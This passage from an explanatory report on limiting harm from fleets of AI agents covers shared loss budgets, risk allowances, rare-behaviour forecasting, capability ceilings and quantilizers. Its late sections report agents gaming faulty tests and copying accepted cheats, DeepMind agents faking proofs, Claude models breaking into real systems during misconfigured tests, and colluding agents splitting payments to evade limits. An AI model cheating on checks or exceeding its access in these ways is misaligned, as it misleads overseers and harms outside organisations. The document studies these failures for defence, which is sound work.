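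Citigroup had a firm limit of $2 billion for each stock, but its London desk had none for the whole basket. With 349 stocks in the basket, the individual limits alone would have allowed orders totaling $698 billion. These limits stopped some of the orders, but others worth $196 billion reached the bank's trading algorithm. Further checks suspended most of these sell orders, but the algorithm began executing the rest.

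The trader noticed something was wrong about ten minutes after the selling started and needed several attempts over the next three and a half minutes to cancel the orders. By then the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares, or about $100 million a minute. One of the teams meant to monitor trades in real time sent its warning email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

The London desk had a $100 million warning level for the whole basket, which traders could override. The warning failed because the system lacked the market data to value the basket, and the message about this was at the bottom of a list of 711 alerts. A safer design would have refused any order it could not value. Citigroup's New York desk had used a firm limit on whole baskets for about nine years.

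Firms still make similar mistakes. FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, notes in *Market Access Rule* that some set their limits at unreasonable levels and some rely on several separate systems without considering the total across them.

### Fifty purchasing agents and one price alert

The Citigroup case involved one person and one basket, so a single extra limit would have been enough. In a fleet, many agents place orders, and a check on one agent at a time can't measure the total. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) proves a similar result for certain rules about how agents use information. If each run complies with the rules on its own and only the combination breaks them, a monitor that examines single runs and never raises a false alarm will catch none of the violations.

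*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) applies a shared limit to AI agents. Its example is a company with 50 purchasing agents, each responsible for one product line. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000 and has a limit on how often it can order. The company is willing to risk losing $250,000 in a trading day. On a normal day, the agents buy at different times and stay well within that limit.

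Then a supplier's price jumps, and all 50 agents receive an alert that it makes sense to buy now. If each places one order at its cap, the company has committed to $2.5 million of purchases, even though every order is within its limit and no agent has malfunctioned.

The company could divide its $250,000 equally, letting each agent risk $5,000 a day. This would keep the total within the limit, but an agent with a good reason to buy couldn't use the allowances of the 49 idle agents. The SEC permits brokers to divide a customer's limit among exchanges in this way, with the same drawback. A shared budget avoids this drawback by keeping one balance for all the agents.

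### What each action costs the budget

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler deduct an action's *residual loss* from the budget, which is the loss that remains after refunds, reversal and recovery. A cancelled draft order might leave almost no loss, while a signed long-term contract might leave a large one. Counting every action equally would restrict contracts too little or drafts too much.

Nobody knows the residual loss of a purchase in advance, so each purchase is charged to the budget at a high estimate, which the actual loss should stay below in 95% of cases. In the simulation, the company recovers 75% of the price on average when it undoes a purchase, but in the worst 5% of cases it loses more than 52%. A $15,000 purchase therefore uses 0.52 × $15,000 = $7,800 of the budget, although its average residual loss is $3,750.

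Each agent has its own account, and so do the workflow it belongs to and the company as a whole. When an agent proposes a purchase, trusted software outside the agent does the following:

1. It works out the charge from the type of action and the amount.
2. For each of the three accounts, it adds the charge to the amount already reserved or spent.
3. If any total exceeds that account's budget, it refuses the purchase.
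4. Otherwise, it reserves the charge in all three accounts and lets the purchase go ahead.
5. It later confirms the charge, or releases it if the purchase was cancelled.

Suppose the company's account stands at $245,000. A $15,000 purchase would bring the account to $252,800, so the software refuses the purchase. A $9,000 purchase would add $4,680, bringing the account to $249,680, and can still go ahead.

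Checking the budget and reserving part of it have to happen as one indivisible operation. Otherwise, two agents could both see that $5,000 was left and each spend it. The SEC similarly decided to count orders instead of completed trades.

The software identifies each action from the tool and the request, so the agent never chooses the label that determines how much is deducted from the budget. If the software doesn't recognize an action, it deducts the largest amount that could apply. Citigroup's basket check lacked this protection. Chen's risk budget, described earlier, also set the deductions outside the agent, but it covered one agent's sequence of actions rather than a whole fleet's.

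In a test on one computer, reserving and confirming a charge took 2.6 millionths of a second. The test kept everything in memory, so a real system would be slower. A company whose agents run in several data centres would also have to synchronise the balance across them before each purchase, because agents using separate copies could spend the same money twice.

### How the two kinds of limit compared

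The simulated day has 1,000 time steps. In each normal step, an agent has a 0.05% chance of proposing a purchase. After the alert, the chance rises to 5% for 50 steps. With 50 agents, there are about 24 proposals in the normal steps and about 125 in the 50 steps after the alert. The typical purchase is around $15,000.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler ran this 300 times. With only local limits, the company's losses exceeded its tolerance every time and averaged 2.4 times the tolerance, or about $600,000. With the shared budget, losses never exceeded the tolerance and averaged 0.48 times that amount. The average is this low because a full budget holds charges equal to 52% of the purchase prices, while the average loss is 25% of those prices, and 25 ÷ 52 is about 0.48.

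They then changed the number of agents but kept the tolerance at $250,000.

| Agents | Average loss with local limits | Average loss with shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within tolerance | About $120,000 |
| 50 | 2.4 × tolerance ($600,000) | About $120,000 |
| 200 | 9.7 × tolerance ($2.4 million) | About $120,000 |
| 1,000 | 48 × tolerance ($12 million) | About $120,000 |

The loss per agent hardly changes, at about $12,000, so the figure of 48 is less dramatic than it sounds. The total loss rises in proportion to the number of agents, as the load swing does with heat pumps. A company that grew from 50 purchasing agents to 1,000 would probably also accept a larger daily loss. The last column shows a more useful result, which is that with a shared budget, the owner can add agents without raising the limit on the total loss.

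Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tested a circuit breaker, which stops all purchases once recorded losses reach $250,000. Total losses were 1.03 times the tolerance when losses were recorded instantly and 2.2 times the tolerance when they were recorded 50 steps late, almost as bad as with no breaker. The burst lasted only 50 steps, so a breaker with that delay stops the agents after most of the damage. The stopping bound predicts this, since a longer delay means a larger *T*.

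Splitting a large payment into small ones didn't evade the budget either. In one test, colluding agents tried to move $1.5 million in pieces below the individual cap. Local limits allowed all of it, while the shared budget allowed $459,000 no matter how small the pieces were, because a split payment uses as much of the budget as a single one. Limiting each agent to 5% of the budget reduced the amount allowed to $200,000.

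### The useful work that a budget refuses

The budget limited the loss by blocking most of the purchases after the alert. All the normal purchases before the burst went through, but only 14% of those during it did. Many of the blocked purchases may have been good decisions, since the price really had jumped.

Once the burst has used up the budget, normal purchases also have to wait until the next day. An attacker could therefore provoke a burst to stop the company from buying anything. Separate budgets for each workflow help contain the damage. In a test where one workflow went wrong, limiting it to 60% of the company's budget let an unaffected workflow complete 89% of its work instead of 48%.

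A larger budget allows more purchases but makes the company less safe. When the budget was twice the tolerance, losses exceeded the tolerance in up to 33% of runs. A budget of half the tolerance was still enough for 93% of normal purchases.

The company can also let someone approve extra purchases after the budget runs out. Allowing up to 50 such approvals a day let 93% of the purchases proposed after the burst go ahead, but added $75,000 of exposure. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler record this amount separately and don't count it when deciding whether a run exceeded the tolerance. That is reasonable for judging the software, but an owner who wants to know the worst case has to include it. The approvals also need a limit, because otherwise a person who approves nearly everything would remove the bound.

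A daily budget bounds the charges for only one day. At $250,000 a day, they could reach $7.5 million in a 30-day month. In a test where an attacker spread a campaign over three budget periods, resetting the budget each period let 72% of the campaign through.

### When the prices are wrong

In all the successful runs, the software had the true range of losses and based its charges on it. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also ran tests in which the software didn't have the true range.

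| Error in the prices | Runs in which losses exceeded the tolerance |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| All charges at half the correct level | 32% |
| The alert also cuts average recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| Same, but new prices apply 5 steps into the burst | 39% |
| Colluding agents' final transfers carry a "refundable" label | 77% |

The 59% case is the most worrying, because it requires neither dishonesty nor a mistake in the ordinary prices. If every customer tries to cancel orders on the same day, suppliers may refuse refunds they would normally give. The average loss on a $15,000 purchase then rises from $3,750 to $11,250, while the charge is still $7,800. The budget allows for an event that makes the agents act together, but not for the possibility that the same event makes each action more expensive.

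Raising prices during the burst helps only if the software detects the change almost immediately. With a five-step delay, losses still exceeded the tolerance in 39% of runs, and a ten-step delay was no better than never detecting the change.

The 77% case shows how much depends on the labels. The software is supposed to choose them without trusting the agent, but someone has to write its rules. If those rules treat a final transfer as refundable, the charge for every such transfer is too low. In the simulation, this let colluding agents move $1.0 million instead of $459,000.

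Overcharging is easier to notice than undercharging, which has no visible effect until losses occur. When the charge was four times the correct amount, only 5% of the proposed purchases, by value, went ahead, and the purchasing department would soon complain.

### Why high estimates don't simply add up

Even if the 95% estimate of each action's loss is correct, the sum of those estimates can be less than the fleet's total loss. Suppose an action has a 4% chance of losing $100 and otherwise loses nothing. Since it loses nothing in 96% of cases, a charge that covers 95% of cases is $0. A fleet could take 100 such actions without using any of its budget and lose $400 on average.

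This kind of estimate can be higher when agents fail separately than when they all fail together, even though failing together is the worst case on a grid. Two of these actions that always fail together lose $200 in 4% of cases, so the 95% estimate for the pair is $0. If they never fail together, one of them fails in 8% of cases and the estimate is $100. *Upper Comonotonicity and Risk Aggregation under Dependence Uncertainty* (2024) shows more generally that the worst case for rare losses can be higher than under perfect correlation. It also cites a finding that, for two risks, knowing a limit on their correlation hardly reduces this worst case.

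Bank regulators have long faced the same problem in deciding how much capital a bank should hold. *Convolution Bounds on Quantile Aggregation* (2020) derives upper limits on such estimates that hold for any correlation between the losses, provided the range of each individual loss is known. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler mention another solution, *expected shortfall*, which is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Of the worst five cases in a hundred, the action above loses $100 in four and nothing in the other, so the charge is $80. The sum of these charges is never less than the expected shortfall of the whole fleet. But they would not have prevented the 59% failure if the company had estimated them from days when refunds were easy to get.

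### Do agents really act together?

The simulation assumes that one event can make many agents act alike. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler checked this assumption against 38,452 records of agents working on two public benchmarks. One of them, τ-bench, gives agents customer service tasks. When several agents attempted the same task, the task largely determined which payments, deletions or other outside actions they took.

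The other benchmark, AgentDojo, plants malicious instructions in material that agents read. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler grouped the runs by planted instruction, so the agents in each group had different tasks but encountered the same instruction. On average, 84% of the agents in a group took the same kind of outside action. In the least uniform group, 48% did.

These records make it hard to defend the assumption that agents act independently, but they are weaker evidence about the size of a loss. Agents attempting the same customer service task ought to behave similarly, and two agents that both send a payment may send very different amounts. The records also can't show whether recovery gets harder when many agents act at once, the effect that caused the 59% failure.

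### One allowance of risk for a growing tree of agents

A budget in dollars doesn't suit every harm. An owner may instead want to keep the chance of a disaster, such as a leak of all customer records, below 5%. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) shows how a group of agents can share this kind of risk budget even when they create new agents as they work.

Her example is a coding agent that has to repair a live service. It starts other agents to diagnose the fault and write possible fixes, and those may start more. Most of them work in an isolated copy, where they can't cause the disaster in question, so they use computing power but none of the risk allowance. When an agent asks to do something that could cause the disaster, such as installing a fix on the live service, a separate program estimates the probability of harm and deducts it from the allowance. If too little is left, the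 program refuses the request.

Suppose the allowance is 5% and each request carries a 1% risk. The program can then approve five requests. Let *a₁* be the risk charged for the first request, *a₂* for the second, and so on. Then

**probability of any disaster ≤ a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ ≤ 5%**

This holds whether or not the agents fail independently. Suppose one action causes a disaster in 100 of 10,000 equally likely futures, and another action also causes one in 100. If these futures are all different, a disaster happens in 200 of the 10,000, or 2%. If some are the same, it happens in fewer. Adding the probabilities therefore never underestimates the chance of a disaster, a rule known as Boole's inequality.

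| How two actions with a 1% risk are related | Chance of at least one disaster | Chance of two disasters |
|---|---|---|
| Never fail together | 2% | 0% |
| Fail independently | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Always fail together | 1% | 1% |

The last column shows that the allowance limits the chance of a disaster but not its size. If agents share a flaw, a disaster is less likely than the sum suggests, but they may all cause damage at once. So an owner who has to hold money in reserve still needs a limit on the loss.

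The number of agents does not affect the bound, because an agent can pass on part of its allowance but can't copy it. An agent with 5% could keep 1% and give 2% to each of two others. Even if the splitting continued until there were 2,047 agents, they would all be sharing the original 5%.

Charging only for risky actions also lets the system explore more candidate solutions. In a simulation, Wang compared this rule with a stricter one that charged 1% for every new agent, used or not. The stricter rule limited the system to five candidates. When only risky actions were charged, the best number was 14, and the result was about 6% better after a deduction for the extra computing. The candidates were random numbers, so the size of the benefit for real agents is unknown.

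### Where the risk estimates can fail

The proof requires each risk estimate to be correct for the particular request, given everything that led to it. An estimate that is right on average may not meet this requirement. In Wang's example, half the agents in a group have no chance of causing harm and the other half have twice the average risk. If the average is 1%, the dangerous half have a 2% risk. A parent agent that passes on only the difficult cases may choose from the dangerous half every time. Five requests, each estimated at 1%, would then use up a 5% allowance while carrying a combined risk of up to 10%.

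A shared flaw sets a minimum on the risk. If there is a 2% chance that the underlying model has a defect that is certain to cause a disaster, reducing each agent's separate errors cannot bring the total risk below 2%. A correct estimate for the first request has to include this 2%, even though the agent may look safe when someone tests it alone.

Wang also examines what happens if nobody enforces an allowance and agents keep granting others the power to act. In her model, each agent with that power has a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster, and the total risk depends on how many others it passes the power to on average. If the average is 0.6, the total chance of a disaster is 1.23%. At 1, it is 9.68%, and at 1.4 it is 51.86%. Above 1, the tree of agents may keep growing forever, in which case even a tiny risk per agent eventually leads to a disaster. With an average of 1.4, cutting the risk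 per agent from 0.5% to 0.001% would still leave the total at about 51%. Real trees stop growing at some point, and their agents don't fail independently as the model assumes, but the calculation shows why making each agent safer may not be enough.

Wang doesn't provide a way to obtain the estimates. The method also assumes that the isolated environment prevents the disaster, which is doubtful after the escape OpenAI disclosed in July 2026.

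### When a limit on charges also limits losses

A shared budget provides part of the guarantee that a grid planner has. If the software works and no action can bypass it, total charges can't exceed $250,000, even when every agent acts at the same moment for the same reason. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler distinguish this guarantee from a limit on real losses, which also requires correct prices. A heat pump's 3 kW is a physical maximum that stays the same when the neighbours switch on theirs, but the $7,800 charge for a purchase is an estimate, and one purchase in 20 should cost more even when the estimate is right.

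An owner can get closer to the grid's guarantee by charging the budget for the most that an action could lose. For a purchase paid in advance, that is the full price. The $250,000 budget would then cover 16 purchases of $15,000 instead of 32, and the company couldn't lose more than $250,000 on them even if it recovered nothing. This firmer bound would also reduce how much business the agents could complete. In a simulated mix of refundable and final transactions, agents completed 1.8 times as much business when the budget was charged by residual loss as when it was charged the full price.

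That choice exists only for actions with a known maximum loss, so it isn't available for the supplier emails and code changes in the earlier software company example.

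## What can tests reveal about rare and extreme agent behaviour?

Tests can estimate how often agents will misbehave, even when the behaviour is too rare to appear in the test itself. They can sometimes also show that a model lacks the ability to cause a particular kind of harm. Either result would help with actions like the supplier emails and code changes, but neither limits how much damage a single act can do. The estimate of frequency also holds only while agents face the same conditions as in the test, and newer models may soon gain the missing ability.

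### Forecasting behaviour that never appeared in the test

Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, and users then send it billions. If an agent handles 1,000 test queries without a bad response, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3 queries in 1,000 would produce one. At 3 in 1,000, a fleet that handled 10,000 queries a day would give about 30 bad responses daily.

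Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same test in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A language model's output is partly random, so it may refuse a dangerous request many times and then answer it. A query's *elicitation probability* is the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries that the model refused in the test may have elicitation probabilities as different as one in a billion and one in a thousand.

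The forecast takes four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the much larger number of queries expected in real use.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums such as the highest flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores follow the Gumbel shape, which makes the line in step 3 approximately straight.

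The line has a simple consequence. If we write the highest elicitation probability as 10 to a negative power, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks that power by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. The power has shrunk to three quarters of its size, so we keep multiplying by three quarters:

| Queries | Power of ten | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
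|---|---|---|
| 100 | −8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | −6 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text, so a single calculation gives the chance of one particular harmful sentence. Researchers can therefore measure a probability as low as 10⁻⁸ without sampling millions of responses. Jones and colleagues used this method in most of their experiments.

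### How accurate the forecasts were

They generated 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They compared their method with a log-normal baseline. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores, so its forecast of the extremes depends mostly on ordinary queries.

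The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. The last row comes from a different experiment, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about topics such as avoiding shutdown. Each system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its assistant) gave the model a different job and personality.

| What they forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal baseline |
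|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The extreme-value method is clearly better, but an error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. In the heat pump calculation, that would turn 3 MW into 60 kW or 150 MW. Forecasts of the highest probability came within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so some of the others must have been far worse. These forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, because they make a model look safer than it is.

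A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to real use. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for useful instructions, instead of calculating the chance of one fixed sentence. Their estimates of the highest probability were then off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. But all these experiments used models that are now old, and it is much easier to test how a model answers an invented question than how it handles a long task with a browser and a mailbox.

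### Asking the same question 10,000 times

A fleet may in effect repeat one query thousands of times, for example when 10,000 agents read the same web page. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of repetition using 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without the special wording that people use to get around safety training.

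| Model | Requests with a harmful response at one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Larger models may do much better, but an owner can learn little from a single try about what will happen over 10,000 tries. Two models with the same result after one try differed by ten percentage points after many.

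Generating 10,000 responses to every query takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful responses more common, then correct for this by giving less weight to responses that the original model was less likely to write than the altered one. Suppose the altered model responds harmfully 10% of the time, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to write each of those responses. The original's rate is then 10% ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. In 500 responses, the altered model would produce about 50 harmful ones, while the original would have about a 5% chance of producing even one.

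This matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. But it requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a query without intending to attack the model could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. A careful estimate for one wording can therefore be badly wrong for another. They again use extreme value theory to predict the risk from untested queries.

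### The worst of many queries

The basic formula for a maximum is short. Let *F* be the chance that a single query's risk stays at or below some threshold. The worst of *n* queries stays below it only if all of them do, which has probability *F* × *F* × … × *F*, or *Fⁿ*. So

**chance that the worst of n queries exceeds the threshold = 1 − Fⁿ**

Suppose one query in 10,000 is above the threshold, so *F* = 0.9999.

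| Queries | Chance that at least one exceeds the threshold |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

If about one query in 10,000 is dangerous, a company that tests 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. If its agents then handle 100,000 queries, they will almost certainly receive a dangerous one.

The formula assumes the queries are independent, but they are not when agents share a trigger. If 1,000 agents read 1,000 different messages, there is a 9.5% chance at least one of them reads a dangerous one. If they all read the same message, the chance is only 0.01%, but a dangerous message would expose the whole fleet at once.

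It also assumes that *F* stays the same after the test. If an attacker finds a style of message that is dangerous once in 100 times, instead of once in 10,000, then 100 messages give a 63% chance of at least one dangerous result. Jones and colleagues did not study such changes, and their simulated attackers never adapted to the model's answers, although real ones probably would. They suggest updating the forecasts during real use, which would help with gradual changes but might be too slow for an attack that reaches every agent within minutes.

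In June 2026, OpenAI tried to bring test conditions closer to real use by simulating a model's deployment before its release. According to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, the median error was a factor of 1.5, and the method could measure behaviour down to a rate of about 1 in 200,000 messages. Behaviour at that rate would still occur about 5,000 times in a billion messages.

### Arguing that a model isn't able to do the harm

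If a model can't do something, it can't cause harm by doing it, no matter how many people ask or what triggers the request. This argument from incapacity doesn't assume that agents fail independently, so it is more like a grid device's power rating than a forecast is. A thousand copies of a model that can't plan a month-long cyberattack may also be unable to plan one, unless they can do it by dividing the work.

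Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July, partly because of limits on what they could do. Its first claim is that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harmful work without anyone noticing.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI agents, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Their review was fairly brief and used only the company's internal version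 of the report, so it isn't an independent measurement of what the models could do.

An agent's inability to do something is also reassuring only about harms that take unusual skill. Deleting PocketOS's database took one short command, which any coding agent can write. If an owner's agents can already delete files, send money and sign contracts, the owner can't use a finding that they couldn't take over a data centre to set an upper limit on ordinary losses.

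### Why the ceiling expires

A test can establish an upper limit on a model's ability only if the tasks are hard enough for the model to fail. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit from the results. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR still judged the model unlikely to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, because the model sometimes misread detailed instructions and chose poor measures of success. This judgement is reasonable, but it rests on a few observed weaknesses that the next model may not have.

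METR had similar trouble with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *The perilous state of frontier AI* reports that METR was unable to measure how long the model could work on software without help. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents could already recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, including some that would take people weeks.

A rough calculation shows how long a ceiling might last. METR measures the length of software task that an agent can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles at a steady rate, then

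**time until the ceiling fails = doubling time × log₂(length needed ÷ length now)**

Suppose a certain kind of harm requires a task 16 times longer than agents can manage today. That is four doublings. *The perilous state of frontier AI* gives METR's estimates of the doubling time for three periods:

| Period behind the estimate | Doubling time | Time until the ceiling fails |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 28 months |
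| From 2024 | 4 months | 16 months |
| 2025 only | 3 months | 12 months |

METR warns against relying on trends over short periods, so the last row is the least certain. Even the slowest trend gives a little over two years, much less than the working life of a heat pump. A new tool or a better way of organising agents could also bring the date forward without any change to the model. Anthropic notes, as one limitation of its own assessment, that capabilities could change suddenly with scale.

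Some ceilings may already be close. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. Faster research would also shorten the time that every other ceiling holds.

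Outsiders can't easily check how much rare or extreme behaviour tests might miss. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is hard to bound the risk confidently even for the next few months. She adds that a good result on an alignment benchmark may mean only that training taught the model to do well on that benchmark.

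### How one accepted cheat spreads

Developers usually test one agent at a time, but agents in a fleet can see one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test how much this changes their behaviour.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade cheating, such as writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer, and required agents to report the problem if they couldn't finish honestly. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

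If each agent in a team of 16 independently had a 7% chance of cheating, we would expect about one to cheat, and the chance of ten or more cheating would be below 1 in 60 million. But if one agent cheats and the other 15 see that the system accepted it, we would expect about 14 of them to copy it, based on the rate Vaid observed.

The jump from 7% to 94% slightly exaggerates the influence of teammates. The team instructions also stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and that sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat. A fairer comparison keeps the sentence and changes only the number of accepted cheats in the record:

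| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still very large, and it persisted when cheats were rejected. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one in the record cheated. They could still see a working method in the code, even though it was labelled unacceptable. Warnings from honest agents helped mainly when they arrived early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had accepted.

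Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the work of six neighbours. Nothing in these networks was labelled "accepted". Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds.

These experiments don't show that every fleet will behave this way, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated when they moved on to a new problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This result may not extend to other models or tasks, since Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

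Similar behaviour occurred outside these experiments, among 100 Google DeepMind agents working on mathematical proofs. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how one agent learned to redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproven claim became trivially true. The platform automatically saved accepted proofs in a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones.

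Influence is harder to measure when agents go looking for a cheat, because they may have been about to cheat anyway. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises this doubt about another swarm, whose agents probably found a message board of exploits only because they were already exploring ways to cheat. Vaid avoided the problem by choosing which agents would see the cheat.

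For a forecast like that of Jones and colleagues, this means the fleet itself can change the distribution of queries. One agent's bad output may become part of another's input, which makes the second agent more likely to produce bad output too. Testing agents one at a time won't reveal this, however many queries the test contains. An owner would have to test groups of agents with the shared records and messages they will have in deployment.

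### How often and how much

Even a perfect forecast of behaviour would leave out the size of the harm. Jones and colleagues record only whether a response shows the behaviour, and Angell and colleagues count each response as harmful or not. Under the same yes-or-no scoring, leaking one customer's address would count the same as leaking a million addresses.

The software company's agent can send 3,000 emails a month. If tests show that one in 1,000 makes a commitment the company didn't want, the company should expect about three such emails a month. If each costs $80 to put right, the expected monthly loss is $240. If one of them accepts a major contract at a tenth of the right price, the loss could be thousands of times larger. Better training might cut the rate to one in 10,000, but the worst email would be just as expensive. To limit even the expected harm, the company would need to know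 something about the cost of each mistake as well as its frequency.

Behaviour that is harmless in a test can also do harm outside it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In a properly isolated simulation, the same commands would have affected only imaginary companies.

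Anthropic found these cases in two searches. It first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three, but it had missed some transcripts with internet access, which contained the fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Four in 481 million would be a poor estimate of the risk, because all four incidents came from tests built by a single partner and most of the other transcripts probably had no internet connection.

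## Can harm be bounded mathematically without listing every action?

Harm can be bounded without listing every action, but every method proposed so far needs another assumption instead. One method starts from a pattern of behaviour that is already safe. Another needs its set of candidate theories of the world to include a correct one, and a third needs an accurate model of the consequences of an agent's actions. On a grid, the rated power of the devices provides the bound, but nobody can yet supply the assumptions needed to bound harm from agents that act freely on the internet.

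### Picking at random from the best actions

An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action will exploit anything the score leaves out. *New paper* (2015), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a system whose task is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. The post summarizes a 2016 conference paper by Jessica Taylor, then a MIRI researcher. She proposed a *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the best actions instead of always taking the top one.

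A quantilizer needs a *base distribution*, a pattern of behaviour that its owner already trusts. This could be the replies a company's staff might write to a customer, weighted by how often they would write each one. The quantilizer ranks the replies by score and picks at random from the best fraction *q*. It picks from the top 1% when *q* is 0.01 and imitates the staff when *q* is 1.

Suppose the staff would take action *a* with probability *p(a)*. If the action is outside the top fraction, the quantilizer never takes it. If it is inside, the quantilizer takes it with probability *p(a)/q*, because the probabilities of the remaining actions must again add up to 1. So with *q* at 0.01, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as before. Now let *c(a)* be the cost of the harm the action does, which may be unknown but can't be negative. Multiplying each cost by its probability and adding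 up gives

**expected cost ≤ sum of c(a) × p(a) ÷ q = (1 ÷ q) × expected cost under the base distribution**

The sum can have two terms or infinitely many. If one in a million staff replies costs $100,000, the expected cost is 10 cents a reply. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 could send such replies at most once in 10,000 times, so its expected cost is at most $10 a reply.

No other rule with the same guarantee gets a better average score than a quantilizer. The guarantee requires that no action become more than 100 times as likely as it is under the base distribution. If a rule made some action 101 times as likely, all of the harm might lie in that action, and the expected harm would be 101 times the staff's. A quantilizer gets the best score within the limit by putting as much probability as it can on the highest-scoring actions. A simpler rule is to draw 100 replies from the base distribution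 and send the best one. It has the same ceiling on expected harm, since one reply can't do more harm than all 100 together.

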